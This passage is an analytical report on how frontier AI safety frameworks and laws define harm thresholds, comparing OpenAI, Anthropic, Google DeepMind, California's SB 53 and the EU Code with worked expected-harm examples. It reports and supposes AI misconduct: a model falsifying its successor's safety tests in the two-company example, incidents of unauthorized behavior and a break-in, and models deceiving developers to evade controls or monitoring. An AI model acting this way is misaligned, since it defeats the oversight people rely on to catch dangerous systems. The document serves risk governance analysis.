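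For cybersecurity, the match is better because OpenAI could describe the attack and design against it. But even there, observed behavior seems to have prompted much of the caution in 2026. The July and September pauses both followed incidents, and the GPT-6.1 delay was about unauthorized behavior. The capability finding in August brought stricter controls and a partial pause.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule is the clearest example of using capability as the trigger. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, not Critical. OpenAI had expected to need its strictest precautions during development only at Critical. The break-in, a fairly small harm, showed that some of those precautions were necessary at High.

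## What the thresholds leave unsaid about the size of the harm

To match safeguards to a danger, a company needs some idea of how bad the danger is. Of the three companies, only OpenAI defines serious harm in deaths and dollars, and its two sets of figures are far apart. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use words such as "catastrophic" and "severe". None of OpenAI's figures appears in the definition of a level for AI research or misalignment, so people who hear that a model has reached one of those levels learn little about how much damage it could do.

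### How large is "severe"?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it covers many smaller harms through its other safety work. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

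If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the older document's threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. The ratio of money to deaths also differs, at $100 million per death in the older document ($200 billion to 2,000 deaths) and $20 million in the newer one ($1 billion to 50 deaths). OpenAI probably didn't intend either ratio, since the newer document's figures closely follow California law.

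The Preparedness Framework uses its definition of severe harm mainly as a minimum that a risk must meet to be covered. The High and Critical levels both concern severe harm, which includes an attack that kills 3,000 people as well as one that kills 3 million. Only the Critical level for biology specifies a larger scale, mentioning millions of deaths. The definition may change in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

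Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in what it calls its plain meaning, for harms on the scale of threats to humanity's existence. It declines to adopt any legal definition and deals with the legal thresholds in separate compliance documents. The word therefore covers events of very different sizes. For novel weapons, Anthropic sets the scale at COVID-19 or worse. For known weapons, it refers to "catastrophic damages" without giving a scale. A reader has to guess that the word means something smaller there, because a chemical attack by a few people with undergraduate training could hardly threaten humanity's existence.

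Google ranks "severe" above "significant" but doesn't say how large either is, even in its glossary. It introduces its AI research levels by saying that risks at those levels "may reach a severe scale", but the levels themselves don't mention scale. Google also leaves out the size of the harm when it tests whether safeguards are adequate, because it checks whether they have reduced the increase in the *likelihood* of harm to an acceptable level. An added chance of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable for an accident that would kill ten people but not for one that would kill a million.

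The table shows how each definition would apply to an invented cyberattack that kills 500 people and costs $5 billion.

| Document | Term | Stated size | Does the attack count? | Use in AI research and misalignment levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No, unless it also gravely injures thousands | None |
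| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic | The most severe potential harms, with no figure | Probably not | A "global catastrophe" in the misalignment threshold, with no figure |
| Google DeepMind | Severe, significant | Not stated | Impossible to tell | The stealth level belongs to the "significant but not severe" tier |

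OpenAI comes closest to connecting its levels with the size of a harm, since it estimates how severe and how likely harm from loss of control would be. But it doesn't publish the estimates in the framework or use them to define its loss-of-control tiers.

### What a crossing leaves open

Without a common scale of harm, two threshold crossings are hard to rank. When OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, it described what the model could do to well-protected systems. If a later model reached Critical for self-improvement, the label and the rule about halting development would be the same, but a manager with only enough security engineers for one of the two problems couldn't tell from the labels which was worse. For biology, the manager would at least have the phrase "millions of deaths" as a guide to the size of the harm.

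It is also unclear how much risk a company may leave in place. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and both OpenAI and Google refer to an "acceptable" level. Suppose safeguards reduce the yearly chance of an event that kills 2,000 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths fall from 20 a year to 0.2. Neither company has published a limit that would show whether 0.2 is low enough, so an outsider who knew all these numbers still couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise.

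Readers also can't tell from the companies' statements which company is running the greater risk. Anthropic rates the risk from its AI research as "low", and METR agreed. OpenAI judges that it has sufficiently minimized the risk from Astra. Even if both companies used the word "low", it could mean 1 in 10,000 at one and 1 in a million at the other, a hundredfold difference.

Capability levels also don't show how close an incident came to disaster. Suppose an engineer discovers, an hour before a release, that a model falsified the safety tests of its successor. If the successor was harmless, the company has avoided only an embarrassment, but if it would have helped someone spread a pathogen, the company has avoided a mass killing. The first model's capabilities are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the company has to work out what would have happened if the release had gone ahead,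 and its capability levels don't require that.

### Two companies past the same threshold

An invented example shows what a harm estimate would add. Two companies have equally capable models that can do all the work of their research staff, so both have crossed the same AI research threshold. Company A lets its model edit the safety tests for the next model, reviews only some of the changes, and protects the model's weights about as well as an ordinary software company would. Company B lets its model run the tests but not change them, and guards its weights much more carefully.

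The expected harm is the sum, over all the scenarios $i$, of the probability $p_i$ of each scenario times its severity $s_i$:

$$E = \sum_i p_i \times s_i$$

Measuring severity in deaths and probability per year, and limiting the list to three scenarios, the calculation might look like this:

| Scenario | Deaths if it happens | Chance at A | Expected deaths at A | Chance at B | Expected deaths at B |
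|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent carelessly damages a hospital's computer systems | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Thieves steal the weights and use the model in an attack | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| The model falsifies safety tests and a dangerous successor causes a disaster | 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 22.2 | | 0.5 |

The chances in the sabotage row are based on the assumption that each model has a 1 in 100 chance per year of making a serious attempt, and that 1 in 10 successful attempts ends in disaster. The companies differ only in how often an attempt gets past them, which is 1 time in 5 at Company A and 1 time in 500 at Company B.

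Company A's expected harm is about 44 times Company B's, although a capability threshold puts them at the same level. The breakdown also shows that Company A should first copy Company B's restrictions on the safety tests, which would cut its total from 22.2 to 2.4. Copying Company B's weight security would cut it only to 20.4. In this example, the security controls that OpenAI requires at High for self-improvement would address less than a tenth of Company A's harm if they only prevented weight theft.

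Counting past incidents would be a misleading way to estimate harm here. The careless accident at Company A is 100 times as likely as the sabotage disaster, so it would probably make up most of the recorded incidents, but it accounts for less than 1% of the expected harm.

Multiplying probability by deaths treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of 2,000 deaths as equal to a 1 in a million chance of 2 million deaths. A company could give more weight to the largest disasters, but it would first have to state how large they are.

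### What California's law supplies

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, contains a definition of catastrophic risk that applies to every covered developer. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

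- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Legislators could have chosen a different number. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the figure as more than 100 people. OpenAI's version is narrower than the law because its 50-person figure counts only deaths. An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 200 would be large enough for California's definition, but it would be large enough for OpenAI's only if it also caused $1 billion in losses.

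The law is a poor fit for automated AI research, which isn't on the list. A model that doubled the speed of research would pose a catastrophic risk under the law only if the speedup could lead to a single incident of a listed kind. The single-incident rule also appears to leave out harms that build up gradually. If an AI system stole $300 from each of 5 million people over two years, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the thefts might not count as one incident.

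The law does not define loss of control, though its item about evading control comes near to a definition. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to even one person, far fewer than the 50 that the definition of catastrophic risk requires. The law also covers one kind of incident in which nobody gets hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the closest the law comes to a rule about near misses, and it depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

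The law doesn't replace capability thresholds. Large developers have to explain how they define and assess thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Because AI research mostly happens inside the companies, a company may have to express the danger from its own research agents in terms of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The public may not see the result, since the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

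The law also sets no limit on probability. A "material" risk could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so a company knows how bad an event has to be to count, but not how unlikely it has to make such an event.

### The EU Code accepts tiers defined by capability

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to create "systemic risk tiers", which they use to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires these tiers to be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". Companies can choose whether to add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.

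The Code lets companies use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for four specified risks, including loss of control. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers are therefore the kind of definition the Code requires, though they may not be measurable. An evaluator would struggle to tell whether a model outperforms the most expert humans on "most complex projects".

The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's definition combines almost the same words with California's list of crimes. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a capability that can be a source of systemic risk, along with skills such as using tools, rather than as one of its four specified risks. This is reasonable, since faster research does no damage by itself, but the Code doesn't specify the size of the loss of control that might follow.

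Companies also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, information the tiers leave out. They can express the estimate in numbers, such as a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros, in a word such as "moderate", or in a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

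The Code connects the tiers to harm by requiring companies to justify how using the tiers keeps each systemic risk acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. This justification is the most important part because it has to explain why a model below a certain capability, or above it with certain safeguards, won't cause too much harm. The EU's AI Office gets the full framework, while the public may get only a summary.

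The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies have to consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss that suggests a model's risk may be unacceptable is a reason to reassess the whole framework. This would be useful for misalignment, because a model caught tampering with a safety test could prompt a review even though its capability tier hadn't changed.

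### Starting from the risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies first set risk thresholds by deciding how much risk would be too much, and then derive capability thresholds from them. A company could still test models for capabilities, but it would have a reason for placing each capability threshold where it did.

For weapons, the derivation is fairly simple. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most $q$ = 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It expects $n$ = 10 groups to attempt such an attack each year, and its safeguards fail to stop a fraction $f$ of them from getting the model's help. If the chances are small, the most the model may add to one group's chance of success is about

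$$u = \frac{q}{n \times f}.$$

With no safeguards, $f$ is 1 and $u$ is 1 in 100,000. This would be a sensible capability threshold, because a less helpful model would stay within the limit even if anyone could use it freely. If the safeguards stop nine groups in ten, $f$ is 0.1 and the model can be ten times as helpful. The same calculation therefore produces both the threshold and the strength of the safeguards that a more capable model would need. (The numbers are again invented.)

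The hard part is measuring how much a model adds to a group's chance of success. For weapons, researchers can run uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who don't. They can measure progress on the steps that lead to an attack, though they can't observe a real one. They can't run a similar study for AI research, because they have no set of similar companies or worlds to assign to normal or doubled progress. A company would have to rely on judgment for the most important number in the calculation.

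Putting numbers on the risk could still be useful for AI research. Suppose a company's leaders believe that doubling the pace of research adds 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of a catastrophe, and they are willing to accept 1 in 100,000. They then need safeguards that remove nine-tenths of the added risk, and someone can ask whether theirs do. If the leaders can't agree on the 1 in 10,000 estimate, they at least learn that they are approving the work for different reasons.

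*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, makes broader recommendations. It advises companies and governments to compare models with a suitable baseline, estimate both the likelihood and the impact of harms, and leave a margin of safety. It also recommends using qualitative assessment alongside the numbers and setting thresholds through discussion among many groups, not only developers. It counts large-scale discrimination and economic loss as intolerable risks, as well as attacks, so it covers gradual harms that the California definition seems to miss.

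"Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence" argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds and for erring on the side of safety where data is scarce. But it doesn't draw explicit red lines for intolerable outcomes, so a company that followed its advice would still have to choose its own limit.

### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Companies could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower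 than firm ones. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%. Scores for risk analysis were generally low, and scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, were lower still.

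| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Under 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Under 10% |

No company defined its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI scored 10% on that criterion because it put numbers on severe harm but didn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance.

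Some companies came closer than others to stating the size of the harm. Meta first described the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each risk domain, then identified the threat scenarios that could cause them, which shows that a framework can start from harm. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse and not for loss of control. Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%, but did best on the criterion for prioritizing the most severe and probable risks. It rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, which is roughly the minimum the EU Code requires.

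The researchers scored only what companies had written down, so the scores don't reflect careful private practices or broken promises. They also checked whether a commitment existed without judging its quality. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Other assessments produced different rankings, and one scored Meta at 5%, well below Google DeepMind.

The scores are also out of date for at least two of the three companies. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite. They marked Google DeepMind down for having no criteria for acceptable misalignment risk, but it has since added some. Neither company has since published a probability or a number of deaths that it would consider too high, so the criticism about tolerance still applies.

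### Would the numbers mean anything?

The main objection to estimating risk in numbers is that the numbers would be falsely precise. Raman and colleagues, who support such estimates, acknowledge that those for rare or novel catastrophes involve debatable assumptions or great uncertainty. They warn that without guidance from regulators, the estimates may produce a very broad plausible range and no clear line. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis because the science is still developing. In its guidelines on training, OpenAI treats the safety cases used in other industries as an aspiration. It says it is hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of AI capability brings unprecedented complexity.

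Readers may trust a precise risk estimate such as "1 in 80,000" more than "low", even if it is only a few people's guess. A company that wants to release a model can also adjust its assumptions until the estimated risk is below the limit, and outsiders will find it hard to prove that any one assumption is wrong. A capability test is harder to adjust in this way, at least if the company publishes the test and its passing score in advance.

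The objection is strongest against a fixed limit. In the two-company example, the estimate that 1 in 10 successful acts of sabotage leads to disaster was a guess. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, Company A's expected harm would be about 2.2 deaths a year instead of 22.2. Company A would then meet a limit of 5 deaths a year, which it exceeds under the original guess.

This objection is weaker against comparisons. The same change would reduce Company B's total from 0.5 to about 0.3, so Company A would still be about seven times as dangerous. Much of the uncertainty about what happens after sabotage applies equally to both companies, so it affects the ranking much less than the totals. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first, or a company choosing between two safeguards, often needs only the ranking.

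The objection also applies mainly to estimates of probability. A company can describe how bad an outcome would be without claiming to know how likely it is, as OpenAI does when it associates its Critical threshold for biology with millions of deaths. For AI research, a company could list the main disasters that faster progress might contribute to and give a range of deaths for each, such as 1,000 to 100,000. Anthropic has partly done this for misalignment by giving a 50% rise in the odds of a global catastrophe as an example of a large enough effect.

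Companies that avoid numbers still have to judge how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, as when Anthropic rates a risk as "low" or OpenAI decides that it has sufficiently minimized one. Publishing a range of estimates, with the assumptions behind it, would let other people dispute those judgments. If the range ran from a trivial risk to an intolerable one, that would be worth knowing before the company decided to go ahead.
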